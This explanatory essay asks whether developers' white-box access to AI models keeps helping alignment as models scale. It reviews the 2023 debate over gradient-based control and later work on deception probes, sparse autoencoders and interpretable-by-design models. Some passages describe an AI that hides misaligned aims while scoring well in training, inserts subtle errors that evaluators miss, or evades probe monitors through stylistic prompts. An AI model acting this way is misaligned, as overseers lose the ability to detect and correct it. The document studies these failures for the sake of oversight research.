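# Whether the advantages of white-box access for AI alignment last as AI systems grow and change

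## What does access to a model's internals offer, and what would make it last?

AI alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend. Today's most capable AI systems are neural networks, which are essentially very large files of numbers. Whoever holds the file can read and change any of the numbers and record everything the network computes as it runs. Researchers call this white-box access. A member of the public using a chatbot has black-box access, which means they can only send inputs and see the outputs.

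Some researchers think white-box access makes AI much easier to align than pessimists fear, because nobody has anything like it for a person or an animal. Others accept that developers have this access but doubt that it makes much difference to alignment. Models also keep growing and changing, so an advantage developers had with a chatbot in 2023 may not apply to its successors.

### Weights, activations and gradients

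A language model takes in text as numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a set of weights, adds up the results and applies a simple fixed function. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and in an ordinary chatbot they stay the same from one question to the next. Activations are the temporary numbers the layers produce for a particular input. The stack outputs a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. IBM's *What is black box AI?* calls the first and last layers "visible" and the ones between them "hidden", but a developer can print out the contents of a hidden layer at any time, though it is hard to know what they mean.

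To train a model, developers choose a measure of error, called the loss, and try to make it small. The gradient lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. Backpropagation computes the whole gradient in one backward pass through the network.

Suppose a toy network has two weights, w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 0.5, and outputs w₂ × w₁ × x. For the input x = 2, the output is 3. If the right answer is 5 and the loss is the squared error, the loss is (3 − 5)² = 4. To find out by trial and error how much each weight matters, a developer would increase w₁ to 3.01, run the network again and see the loss fall to 3.9601. The developer would then restore w₁, increase w₂ to 0.51, run the network again and see the loss fall to 3.7636. The same increase reduces the loss about six times as much for w₂ as for w₁, and finding this out takes one extra run per weight.

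Backpropagation works backward from the loss. The loss changes at a rate of 2 × (3 − 5) = −4 per unit of output. The output changes by w₂ × x = 1 per unit of w₁, and by w₁ × x = 6 per unit of w₂. Multiplying each of these by −4 gives −4 for w₁ and −24 for w₂. The developer computes the −4 at the output once and uses it for both weights, and in a deep network this kind of reuse happens at every layer. Gradient descent, the standard training method, then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. With a step size of 0.01, w₁ becomes 3.04 and w₂ becomes 0.74, the output rises to about 4.5, and the loss drops from 4 to about 0.25.

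The saving is trivial with two weights, but with a trillion, trial and error takes about a trillion runs to find what one run and one backward pass provide. The backward pass takes only a small multiple of the computation of an ordinary run. At a thousand runs a second, the trillion runs would take almost 32 years and yield a single step of training.

This comparison slightly overstates the gradient's advantage. A developer without gradients could change all the weights at random and keep whatever changes helped, which is roughly how evolution works. But with a trillion weights, almost none of a random change goes in a useful direction, so the gap is still enormous. A more serious caveat is that the gradient gives only the effect of a tiny change, on the loss that developers chose, for the examples that they supplied. If a weight affects the model's behaviour only in situations that the examples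 leave out, its gradient is zero.

### Three levers

Shaping means changing a model's behaviour by gradient-based training. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually shape it further, for example with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate the model's answers and training pushes it towards the kind they prefer. Developers can do this without knowing what any particular weight does.

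Reading, also called interpretability, means working out from the internals what a model represents or computes. One simple tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations to tell, say, a thousand true statements from a thousand false ones. If the probe also succeeds on new statements, the activations contain information about truth or about something else that happened to correlate with truth in the training statements, and it takes work to rule out the second possibility.

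Editing changes a model's activations while it runs. In activation steering, the most common form, researchers might record activations on polite and on rude text, take the average difference, and add that direction to the activations as the model writes to make its writing more polite. The weights don't change, and the effect ends when the researchers stop adding the direction. Editing requires less understanding than reading does, because researchers can use a direction that reliably produces politeness without having a full account of politeness. But it requires more than shaping does, because they have to find the direction first.

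### The case for optimism

In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (September 2023), Nora Belrose, then head of interpretability at the research group EleutherAI, made what she called the white box argument. It starts from the feedback loop of noticing misbehaviour, choosing a correction and applying it. Safety depends on this loop because people rarely get a complex system right the first time. The loop works poorly for children and pets. Brain scans pick up coarse traces of electrical activity and blood flow, and implanted electrodes reach a tiny fraction of the brain's 86 billion neurons. Parents therefore work from outside, with role models, rewards and punishments, and some children do the opposite of what they are told.

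AIs, by contrast, give developers "full read-write access to their internals", which makes gradient descent possible. Belrose thought gradient descent "almost impossible to trick". If an AI secretly planned to kill its user, she argued, training would almost surely make the plan less likely, because the plan does nothing to improve the ratings that people give the AI's answers, and gradient descent tends to favour the simplest solution that performs well. She also saw a precedent in the brain's innate reward systems, which update neural circuits directly by simple learning rules and which she counted as a crude white-box method. These systems reliably give people parental instincts and empathy for friends, using reward signals simple enough to fit in the genome.

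In November 2023 Belrose and Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, extended the argument in an essay called "AI is easy to control". Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, quotes it at length and reports that they put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. They added a mechanism to the murder example: training can dismantle the circuitry behind a secret plot and reuse it for something that directly improves performance. They also stressed experiment. Developers can reset an AI's memory after each trial, repeat the trial exactly, and test an intervention in many simulated settings. (They expected each generation of controllable AIs to help control the next, too, but that is a claim about rising capability more than about access.)

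Before Belrose's September essay, Pope had sorted methods of control into three kinds in the same online debate and compared how well each works on people and on AIs.

| Means of control | On people | On AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Offers, threats, arguments and emotional appeals, with consequences for anyone who lies or bullies | Developers control the entire input, can try many prompts without the AI knowing, and can tune a prompt against the model's own internals |
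| Training | Parents, schools and governments reach a small part of a person's experience, and the brain's learning objective is hard to untangle | Developers pick the data, the objective and the reward for each action, then test the result in millions of situations |
| Direct intervention | Crude methods, such as getting someone drunk, and the law forbids most of them | Researchers alter the internals as they please |

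Only part of this advantage comes from white-box access. Anyone with a chatbot account can write prompts, and much of the rest comes from AIs being software without legal rights, which developers can copy and restore to an earlier state. Pope argued that a $50 million process for perfectly controlling one human being would not be worth the money, while the same process for an AI would be, because it works on every copy. These benefits could last even if nobody could make sense of a model's activations, and they could disappear without any change in white-box access, for instance if the law gave AIs protections.

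### What "white-box" meant

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation long pessimistic about AI risk, replied to the essay after only skimming it. In *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, Soares (2023) wrote that having a model's weights is very far from understanding what goes on inside it. Having the weights gave him some hope, but the slow pace of interpretability research took much of it away. He also expected that insight into how networks work would show people how to build more capable ones before it showed them how to align any.

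Pope answered that Soares had misunderstood the white-box argument. The argument was that optimising a system with access to its internals controls it better than optimising it from outside, even if the person running the optimiser has no idea how the system works. Pope said this had almost nothing to do with interpretability.

Pope is right that slow progress in reading a model's internals is no objection to a claim about shaping the model. But his correction also narrows the case for white-box access, since an argument about shaping alone gives no reason to expect that people will be able to see what a model is doing.

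Some of the confusion came from the term "white box". IEEE's *Glass box* defines a white box as a system whose internal structure is visible to the person analysing it, so that the analysis can rest on how the system works. A neural network only partly fits this definition, because all its numbers are visible but how it works mostly is not. IBM calls even open-source models black boxes, because users cannot interpret what happens in each layer. Belrose's wording in September had invited Soares's reading, since she wrote that people can analyse and manipulate programs however they want "at essentially no cost". A commenter protested that a trained model is like a program with a billion unlabelled parameters and no documentation, and that interpretability researchers spend months on a single project. Belrose replied that "essentially no cost" referred to running a gradient-based optimiser.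 She thought this was sufficient for good-enough alignment and described her interpretability work as icing on the cake.

Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI designs, wanted people to stop using the terms "white box" and "black box" and offered two facts that he hoped all sides could accept. The first is that if a language model reliably outputs "apple" after a certain prompt, finding an intuitive explanation of why it did not output "banana" might take decades, whereas the designers of an aeroplane that pitches left in thin air could probably explain the fault quickly. The second is that developers can view any of a model's billions of weights and activations and run gradient descent on them, which nobody can do even to a mouse. Byrnes thought that neither fact alone justified optimism or pessimism. In a comment on Byrnes's post, Kaj Sotala guessed that developing a good toolkit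 for the "apple" question would take less than a decade, provided that developers do not keep switching to architectures that make earlier interpretability work irrelevant.

### How the levers could come apart

If the optimists' case rests on shaping, a lot depends on what gradient descent does to a motive that nobody can see. *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”*, a post critical of the essay, argues that if training produces an agent whose aims have nothing to do with human welfare, and the agent understands that it must score well for now, it will score well. Further training will then improve its ability to score but leave its aims alone, because a wide range of aims would produce the same score.

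The key question is whether a hidden aim helps the model earn its training score. Belrose and Pope assumed that it doesn't. If they are right, the circuitry behind the aim competes for space with useful circuitry, and training tends to repurpose it. But if the agent performs well because it is planning towards its aim, the planning is useful and no gradient pushes against it. It's hard to see how argument alone could settle this, and behaviour during training would not, since it looks the same in both cases. Reading the model's internals could help, so people may need the method that Belrose called icing to check whether the one she relied on, training, has worked.

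In a comment on Byrnes's post, Sam Marks agreed that white-box access is a real advantage and that gradient-based training probably makes it harder for a model to keep cognition that does not improve its score. But he worried that rewarding answers that look good to human evaluators may teach a model to make answers look good without being good, for instance by including subtle errors that evaluators miss. A more efficient optimiser does not solve this problem and would probably find such errors sooner.

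Shaping, reading and editing can therefore fail in different ways. Shaping fails if the score departs from what people want, or if future systems learn by a method that gradients do not govern. Byrnes pressed the second point, asking Belrose and Pope to disavow their essay if the most powerful future AI is trained in a meaningfully different way, such as one in which the weights keep changing during use. Belrose denied that the argument depends on AI resembling a language model; she thought it held wherever developers use some kind of white-box optimisation. Reading is more fragile than shaping because a new design can keep its gradients and still make existing probes useless. Editing could stop working before or after reading does, depending on whether a direction that represents politeness in one model has a usable counterpart in the next.

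### Four tests of persistence

To say that an advantage "persists" could mean several things. Here it means that a lever passes four tests:

1. The lever still works: training still changes behaviour in the intended way, reading still gives true answers, or editing still has the intended effect.
2. It is affordable, in computing and in skilled people's time.
3. It covers the cognition that matters, meaning the thinking that produces the behaviour people are worried about.
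4. Someone able to act on it holds it.

A lever can meet some of these criteria and fail others. Shaping does well on cost because the cost of training a model already includes computing the gradients. Reading adds to the cost of training, and much of the added cost is the time of researchers, who are scarce.

The value of white-box access depends partly on how much of a system's thinking it covers. Belrose and Pope counted full control over an AI's "sensory environment" among its benefits. Byrnes pointed out that a person can lie in bed staring into space and work out something important about string theory, so controlling a capable system's inputs may give rather weak control over what it thinks. *Some quick thoughts* raises the possibility of a superintelligent system made up of many models that oversee and report on one another, in which case the thinking that matters may be spread over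 all of them.

The last test is about people and institutions. Developers have white-box access to their own models, and outsiders usually do not. On its *All Science Papers* page, Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for safety, summarises a paper on giving outside evaluators this access. It holds that white-box evaluations can give stronger assurance, because knowing that a model does the right thing for the right reason is better than only watching it do the right thing. Companies worry that an outsider with the weights could steal or publish them. Apollo Research takes the worry seriously but thinks that comparable industries, such as cybersecurity, have solved similar problems. It suggests technology that would let evaluators analyse a model's internals without being able to copy them.

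Having a means of controlling AI also doesn't ensure that people will use it. Byrnes assumed for the sake of argument that controlling AI had an easy technical solution and still thought a catastrophic takeover likely, partly because some people would deliberately build AIs with strong aims of their own, and others would trust safeguards that do not work.

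## Are larger models easier or harder to read, and at what cost?

Reading a model's internals, unlike shaping, adds to the cost of training it. If larger models are harder to read, this added cost grows with each generation, and reading could become unaffordable even if it still works.

Whether larger models are harder to read depends on what counts as reading. Researchers measure at least three things. They test whether people can label a single unit of the network, such as a neuron, by working out what makes it respond. They test whether a probe can recover a concept chosen in advance. They also break a layer's activations into components and test how much of the activity the components explain.

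These measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose a new model has twice as many activations per layer as the old one and stores twice as many concepts. A probe for "this text is in French" might work slightly better, because it has more activations to use. A decomposition with the same number of components as before would probably miss more, because there are more concepts to capture. Whether anyone could label a given neuron would depend on how the model spread its concepts across its neurons.

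### Labelling single units

Researchers had some reason to hope that scale would make units easier to label. Networks seem to store more concepts than they have units (superposition), so one unit often responds to several unrelated things. A larger network has more units, so it might have one for each concept.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used nine image-recognition models to test whether scale makes models easier to interpret. The smallest, GoogLeNet, had 6.8 million parameters (roughly, weights) and the largest had 89 million. Some had learned from about a million images and others from 400 million.

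The researchers picked 767 units at random and paid more than 1,900 people to answer questions about them. For each question, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that barely did, then picked which of two new images would activate it more. Someone who understood what the unit responds to should get this right, and someone guessing would be right half the time.

Across more than 130,000 answers, participants scored about 80% for all nine models when the example images were real photographs. The models' accuracy at recognising images ranged from about 60% to about 85%, but the more accurate ones were no easier to label. The newest designs did worse than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. The 80% score also overstates how readable the units are, because the two new images came from the extremes of what the unit responds to. Scores fell dramatically when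 the images were less extreme.

All nine models are tiny by today's standards, and a 13-fold range in size is not much to draw a trend from. The study also tested the networks' original units, whereas much later work tries to construct better ones first. Still, the study counts against the idea that superposition disappears on its own as networks grow. One result also suggests that the training method can matter more than size. When the example images were synthetic ones generated to strongly activate the unit, participants did significantly better on a model trained to resist adversarial images (images altered slightly to fool a network) than on the ordinary version of the same model.

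### Probing for a chosen concept

The evidence on probes is more encouraging. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, compared four sizes of Gemma 3, a family of open-weight language models from Google. The four models share one basic design and differ mainly in size. Each model answered factual questions, sometimes after being told to be honest and sometimes after being told to give false answers. Kumar recorded the activations at the end of each answer and trained a probe to tell the two kinds of answer apart.

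The usual score for such a probe is the AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen deceptive answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The probes were nearly perfect on ordinary answers at every model size. Kumar then told the models to answer in eight unusual styles, such as pirate talk, slang and formal academic prose.

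| Size of model (parameters) | Ordinary answers | Eight unusual styles | Four unseen styles, after training on varied styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.999 | 0.652 | not tested |
| 4 billion | 0.998 | 0.759 | 0.979 |
| 12 billion | 0.999 | 0.609 | not tested |
| 27 billion | 1.000 | 0.485 | 0.983 |

The probe for the largest model did no better than chance on the unusual styles, so an instruction to talk like a pirate could be enough to defeat a monitor trained only on plain answers. Kumar thinks this happened because larger models follow style instructions more faithfully. The probes relied partly on surface cues in the plain answers, and those cues are lost when a model fully adopts another style. Kumar trained new probes on plain answers plus four of the styles and tested them on the other four. They scored 0.979 at 4 billion parameters and 0.983 at 27 billion, and Kumar concluded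 that the decline with size came entirely from narrow training data.

That conclusion is probably too strong. In the second experiment, the probe for the largest model read layer 34 instead of layer 27. On the four styles held back for testing, the original probe had averaged 0.485. A probe trained on the same plain answers but reading layer 34 averaged 0.921, and the varied training data raised this to 0.983. Most of the recovery therefore seems to come from the choice of layer. The information was still there in the largest model, but finding it depended on reading the right layer. The best layer for ordinary answers was 97% of the way through the 4-billion-parameter model and 44% of the way through the 27-billion-parameter one, so a developer can't just reuse the setting from the last model.

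A more serious problem is that the probes may be detecting an instruction to deceive, which is in the prompt anyway, and not deception. In 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive examples, the model had been unable or unwilling to lie and gave the correct answer, yet the probes flagged these answers as reliably as real lies. Kumar points out that an intention to deceive would produce the same result, and a monitor for intentions would be valuable. But people worry most about a model that deceives without anyone telling it to, and the experiment contains no examples of that.

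Covering every kind of deception with one probe may also be harder in larger models. Kumar used three kinds: false answers to factual questions, deception while playing a character, and statements that contradict what the model appears to believe. A probe trained on the character-playing cases scored 0.854 on the belief cases in the 4-billion-parameter model but only 0.222 in the 27-billion one, which means it usually ranked the answers the wrong way round. The trend is uneven (the same test gave 0.797 at 1 billion and 0.433 at 12 billion), but the average over all such pairings of training and test kinds also fell from 12 billion to 27 billion. If larger models represent different kinds of deception more distinctly, developers will need to train a probe for each kind, which they can't do for kinds they haven't thought of.

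White-box access still offered a large advantage here. A simple classifier that saw only the words of the answers scored close to chance at all four sizes. Kumar cites Parrack and colleagues, who found only a modest advantage for probes over text-only methods, so this gap may be partly due to the classifier's simplicity. Kumar also cites Boxo and colleagues, who found that probes for deception improved with model size, from near chance at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.8 to 0.9 at 7 to 14 billion.

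### Do representations get sharper?

Probes may work better on better models because those models represent the world more accurately, which leaves a clearer signal to find. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) looked for this effect in a setting simple enough that the right answer is known. A small random process moves between three hidden states and emits the letters A, B and C. The best way to predict the next letter is to track the probability of each hidden state. Earlier researchers had found that small transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) learn to do this, and that a probe can read these probabilities from their activations.

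Farrugia-Roberts trained 16 transformers for 10 million steps each and measured the probe's error along the way. The error fell smoothly, roughly as a power law, while the models' predictions improved. This fits the idea that better performance and clearer internal structure go together. But in one model trained for 100 million steps, the probe's error stopped falling, rose and then seemed to level off.

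The suggested explanation is that a network of limited size can't represent the right probabilities perfectly, so it may settle on an approximation. If it passes close to the right probabilities on the way, the probe's error will dip and then rise to a plateau, whose height depends on how far the approximation is from the right probabilities. Farrugia-Roberts admits that a simple version of this model doesn't match the measurements quantitatively.

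These networks had about 142,000 parameters each, and the experiment varied training length, not network size, so it is weak evidence about frontier models. It does show how a probe could get worse without the model getting worse, if people are looking for something slightly different from what the model has learned.

### Decomposing a whole layer

A probe finds only what someone thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to list everything a layer represents, without anyone choosing the concepts first. Researchers train one roughly as follows:

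1. They run the model on a large amount of text and record the activations of one layer for each token (a word or piece of a word).
2. An encoder turns each set of activations into scores for a much larger number of components, say 100,000.
3. The autoencoder keeps the highest scores, perhaps 32 of them, and sets the rest to zero.
4. Each component has its own direction in the space of activations. A decoder multiplies the 32 directions by their scores and adds them up to rebuild the original activations.
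5. Gradient descent adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce the difference between the original and the rebuilt activations.

The limit of 32 is meant to make the components meaningful. Representing each token with only a few components pushes each one to stand for something that recurs in many texts. What each component stands for is not specified in advance, and labelling the components is a separate step.

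*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) is the best-known early attempt to do this at scale. The team trained an autoencoder with 16 million components on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens. One obstacle was that components stopped responding to any input during training, as many as 90% of them without countermeasures. They reduced this to 7% in their largest autoencoder.

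To see how much the autoencoder had missed, Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at that layer with the rebuilt ones and ran the rest of the model. By one common measure, the autoencoder recovered 98.2% of the model's performance. But that measure uses a very low baseline, setting the activations to zero, which wrecks the model. Gao and colleagues preferred to estimate how much computing it would take to train a model that performed as well as the patched GPT-4. They found it would take about 10% of the computing used to train GPT-4, so the autoencoder had left out information that mattered a great deal to the model's performance.

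Gao and colleagues also compared models of different sizes that share GPT-4's design, which provides some of the most direct evidence on size. With the number of active components fixed at 32, autoencoders for larger models needed more components to reach the same error, and the error fell more slowly as components were added. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, 2026) reports a consistent result. With about 32,000 components, its autoencoders explained 79.6% of the variation in the activations of a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, and 74.3% in one with 8 billion.

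The damage an autoencoder does to a model's predictions shows no such clear trend. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that replacing the activations of Pythia models with the autoencoder's reconstructions raised the loss by 0.176 at 70 million parameters, 0.159 at 160 million, 0.108 at 1.4 billion and 0.238 at 6.9 billion. In the Gemma 2 family, the increase was slightly smaller at 9 billion parameters than at 2 billion. These figures can make large models look easier to read than they are, because loss gets harder to reduce as models improve. The same increase in loss therefore cancels the gains from more training in a stronger model.

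### What halving the error costs

Larger autoencoders explain more, so a developer could try to keep up with larger models by adding components. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how quickly this pays off. They didn't use a language model's layers. Their data were text embeddings, lists of numbers that summarise a whole document, for about 425,000 scientific abstracts. They found that the error followed a simple formula:

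error = c × n^(−α)

Here n is the number of components, c is a constant, and α lay between 0.12 and 0.18, depending on how many components could be active at once. To halve the error, a developer needs a new number of components, n′, such that

c × n′^(−α) = ½ × c × n^(−α).

The constant c cancels, which leaves n′/n = 2^(1/α). The developer needs about 47 times as many components if α is 0.18, and about 320 times as many if α is 0.12. Starting from the 16 million components that OpenAI used, the developer would need between 750 million and 5 billion.

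O'Neill and colleagues also fitted the error against the computing used for training and found exponents between 0.11 and 0.16. Halving the error would therefore take between 76 and 545 times as much computing.

These are long extrapolations. The largest autoencoder in the study had only about 4.5 times as many components as the smallest, so the formula may not hold over a 320-fold increase, especially on different data. Within the range measured, doubling the number of components cut the error by about 8% to 12%.

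For GPT-4 the outlook is probably worse. Gao and colleagues found that a pure power law did not fit well and that they had to add a floor, an amount of error that remains however many components the autoencoder has. With 32 active components, their fitted formula for GPT-4 simplifies to

error ≈ 1.49 × n^(−0.163) + 0.20,

where an error of 1 is what one would get by always guessing the average activations. With 16 million components the first term is about 0.10, so the total is about 0.30. With a billion components it would be about 0.25. Halving the error from 0.30 to 0.15 would be impossible, because the floor alone is 0.20.

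Allowing more components to be active at once lowers the error. With 128 active, the same formula gives about 0.23 at 16 million components. But then someone who wants to understand how the model processed a single token has 128 components to think about, which partly defeats the purpose.

Koriagin and colleagues fitted a different formula to a layer of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and also found a limit. They estimate that an autoencoder with 32 active components would explain about 76% of the variation, even with unlimited size and training data. The best one they trained explained 72%.

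### What the floor might be made of

If the unexplained remainder is just noise, failing to decompose it does no harm. Gao and colleagues mention this possibility, but also that the activations may contain structure autoencoders can't capture. Work from 2025 and 2026 explores the second possibility.

An autoencoder assumes that each concept corresponds to a direction, which can be more or less present. Some concepts seem to have a different shape. The days of the week form a cycle, for example, and a model could represent them as points around a circle. Researchers call such a shape a feature manifold, and an autoencoder has to approximate it with straight pieces.

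*The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the geometry of a model's activations matters in practice. It used 844 ready-made autoencoders covering every layer (68 in total) of two Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. Adding components reduced the error faster in some layers than in others, and the geometry of a layer's activations predicted this rate better than the layer's position in the network did.

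They then trained autoencoders on 150 artificial shapes. The number of independent directions in which a shape extends controlled how quickly extra components helped, and its curvature controlled how much error remained with the largest autoencoders. If the same is true of real models, part of the error floor is meaningful structure that adding components won't remove. The evidence on real models is thinner because, for most layers, the researchers could compare only two sizes of autoencoder, too few to estimate a floor.

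The study also casts doubt on cost forecasts based on a single layer, such as OpenAI's formula for GPT-4. Some layers may be much harder to decompose than others, and understanding a whole model requires decomposing many of them. Gemma 2's 844 autoencoders, for example, cover only two fairly small models.

Curved features could also waste components. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) notes that training rewards an autoencoder only for reducing error. A new component can represent a rare concept, which reduces the error a lot on a few tokens, or divide a common circle into finer slices, which reduces it slightly on a great many tokens. If finer slicing remains useful for long enough, nearly all new components will go into slicing. In one simulation, an autoencoder with 100 million components found only 3 million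 distinct features.

This would be bad for safety, because the concepts that matter most to an overseer, such as a plan to deceive, may be rare. But Michaud and colleagues don't claim that it happens in real autoencoders. Whether it does depends on how common different features are and on the shapes of the curved ones, and nobody knows either. When they trained autoencoders on artificial circles whose points also varied in their distance from the centre, slicing soon stopped helping and the problem disappeared. They think real features might be like this.

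### Cheaper training

Other researchers have recently tried to reduce the storage needed to train autoencoders. Training requires a huge number of activations, and storing them all would take 9.5 terabytes for one of the runs that Koriagin and colleagues describe. They found that an autoencoder can learn from the same activations many times with almost no loss of quality, provided the stored set is varied enough. Reusing activations this way cut storage by a factor of 8 to 64.

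The savings shrink as autoencoders grow, which is when developers need them most. The amount of distinct data required grew roughly in proportion to the number of components. In the largest training runs, the method cut that amount by a factor of 64 for an autoencoder with about 16,000 components, but by a factor of 8 for one with about 128,000. If the proportion held up to 16 million components, the autoencoder would need roughly 20 billion distinct activations, half as many as OpenAI used. This extrapolates to about 125 times as many components as the study's largest autoencoder had, so it's only a hint that the method may save less at the frontier. Koriagin and colleagues also didn't measure how much time their method saves. It avoids rerunning the language model to produce fresh activations, but the autoencoder still has to process the same total number.

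A more radical way to save resources would be to shrink the autoencoder itself. The design in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) fixes in advance which decoder values can be non-zero, so it has far fewer values to learn, and it keeps most of the language model's performance. Reducing the resources needed per component by a constant factor helps, but a developer who needs 47 or 320 times as many components will quickly use up the gain.

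### Can AI do the labelling?

An autoencoder gives developers a list of unnamed components that can run to millions, too many for people to label by hand. At one minute per label, checking 16 million labels would take one person about 130 years of full-time work. Researchers therefore already use language models to label the components.

O'Neill and colleagues used one model to write labels and a cheaper one to test them. The first received some abstracts that strongly activated a component and some that didn't, and proposed a label. The second received only the label and predicted whether each of six other abstracts would activate the component. The median correlation between these predictions and the actual activations was between 0.85 and 0.98 for the astronomy papers and between 0.65 and 0.71 for the computer science papers. The researchers wanted to use more test abstracts but cut the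 number because of the cost. At six predictions per component, testing all of OpenAI's autoencoder would take 96 million predictions, and testing an autoencoder with 5 billion components would take about 30 billion.

The labels also became less accurate as the autoencoders grew. O'Neill and colleagues think that smaller autoencoders learn broader concepts, which are easier to name. A larger one might divide a component for "galaxies" into several for particular kinds of galaxy, and a label has to be more precise to tell these apart. Gao and colleagues, however, used simple word patterns as explanations and found that autoencoders with many components and few active at once were the easiest to explain. Their method was cruder and used much less computation, so the two results may not conflict, but they leave it unclear whether a larger autoencoder is easier or harder to label.

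Cheap labels can also look better than they are. Gao and colleagues describe a component that responded to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A label that covered every use of "stop" got a high score, because the scoring method mostly checked whether the label covered the cases where the component was active and gave little weight to false positives. Testing for false positives with GPT-4 was extremely expensive, and the problem got worse as the researchers scaled up and the components became more specific.

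AI labour therefore removes one obstacle, the shortage of skilled people's time, and replaces it with a computing cost. It also helps with the research itself. Farrugia-Roberts credits Anthropic's Claude models with help on experiments and plots, and Claude helped write the code for *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*. But none of these researchers measured how much time or money this saved. AI labour could change the exponent in the formula for error only indirectly, if AI systems found better methods of decomposition, which is possible.

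If AI labels a model's components, someone also has to check the labels. A developer worried about deception can search 16 million labels for the word instead of reading them all, but the search works only if the right component has the right label. Components for rare and unfamiliar things are probably the hardest to label well, since there are few examples to learn from. An activation verbalizer, a model trained to describe another model's activations in ordinary language, wouldn't need the list of components, but someone would still have to check its descriptions.

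### Models built to be readable

All the methods covered so far try to explain a model after developers have trained it. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, make readability part of the training instead. They work at Guide Labs, which builds such models, and they report the most optimistic results on the question of size.

Their method relies on AI labelling from the start. An automatic system called Atlas extracted more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents, then marked which concepts appear in each passage of more than a trillion tokens of training text. The researchers put a concept module between the main body of the language model and the step that chooses the next word. The module expresses the model's internal state as the sum of the labelled concepts, additional concepts that the model learns on its own, and a remainder.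 Because the final step adds up contributions, anyone with access can calculate exactly how much each concept contributed to each word.

The researchers trained models of many sizes, over a thousandfold range of computing, and tracked four measures:

- how accurately the model detects the labelled concepts in a text;
- how well it keeps the labelled concepts separate from the ones it works out for itself;
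- how much of each prediction passes through the concept module;
- whether each labelled concept promotes words that match its label, as judged by another language model.

All four measures improved as computing increased. Extrapolating the trends to Steerling-8B, a much larger model with 8 billion parameters, had mixed success. On average, 87.6% of each prediction passed through the concept module, against a forecast of 91.5%. The match between concepts and words scored 3.77 out of 5, against a forecast of 3.87. For the separation of concepts, one way of extrapolating was too pessimistic and the other too optimistic.

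If these trends continue, larger models of this kind will be easier to read, contrary to the usual worry. But Guide Labs chose the measures, and training directly targeted three of the four, so improvement on those three is unsurprising. The exception is the match between concepts and words, which makes it the most interesting measure. More importantly, the 87.6% includes concepts that the model learned on its own and that nobody has labelled. The share that passes through human-labelled concepts must be smaller, and only that share can be read without further work. A hidden plan could run through the unlabelled part, and developers would then have to go back to interpreting unnamed components.

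Building in readability seems to add only modest overhead to large models. The concept module makes up about 89% of the parameters in a model with 10 million, but 4% in Steerling-8B, and Madsen and colleagues expect it to fall below 1% in frontier models. Readability also doesn't seem to have badly hurt Steerling-8B's performance. The model came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models whose developers had used 2 to 16 times as much computing.

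The forecast that the module's share will fall assumes a fixed list of concepts. With a fixed list, the module grows in proportion to the network's width while the rest grows with the square of the width, so the module's share shrinks. But experience with autoencoders suggests that larger models have more concepts to explain. If the list has to grow with the model, the module will take a larger share than forecast, and Atlas will also have to find and label the additional concepts.

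## What have developers learned by looking inside frontier models?

Developers can't go back and build labelled concepts into the training of an existing frontier model. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a new method for reading existing models with little compute. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) tested it on Claude models ranging from the small Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6 and applied it to scenarios from Anthropic's own safety audits. Anthropic has since released more capable models, so these results cover recent frontier models but not the latest ones.

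The new method, the Jacobian lens, joins several others. The table mostly follows Gurnee and colleagues' own comparison.

| Method | What researchers get | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | A score for one concept they chose in advance | May detect information that the model holds but doesn't use |
| Sparse autoencoder | A long list of features | Expensive to train, and someone has to label the features |
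| Attribution graph | A diagram of which features led to a particular output | Explains one input at a time |
| Activation verbalizer | A description in sentences | Expensive, and may invent things |
| Jacobian lens | A ranked list of single words | Misses concepts that have no one-word name |

One kind of activation verbalizer resembles a sparse autoencoder with text in the middle. One network describes the activations in text, another tries to reconstruct them from the description, and training reduces the reconstruction error. A description that allows a good reconstruction must contain some real information about the activations, but most of that information could come from one accurate sentence while the sentence next to it is made up.

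Researchers also look for directions that represent emotions. Gurnee and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Sofroniew and colleagues, who found that a model uses the same directions whether an emotion belongs to the user, a third person or the model's own character. So an active direction for desperation does not show whose desperation it represents.

### How the Jacobian lens works

A transformer keeps a running list of numbers for each token, and every layer reads the list and adds to it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the list by a fixed table, W, to get a score for every word (or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. The numbers halfway through are harder to interpret because later layers have yet to transform them. The lens estimates what those layers would do:

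1. Researchers run the model on a text and pick a layer and a token. Backpropagation gives the rate at which each number there affects each number in the last layer, at that token and at all later ones. A table of such rates is called a Jacobian.
2. They average these tables over many tokens and 1,000 texts, which leaves one table, J, for each layer.
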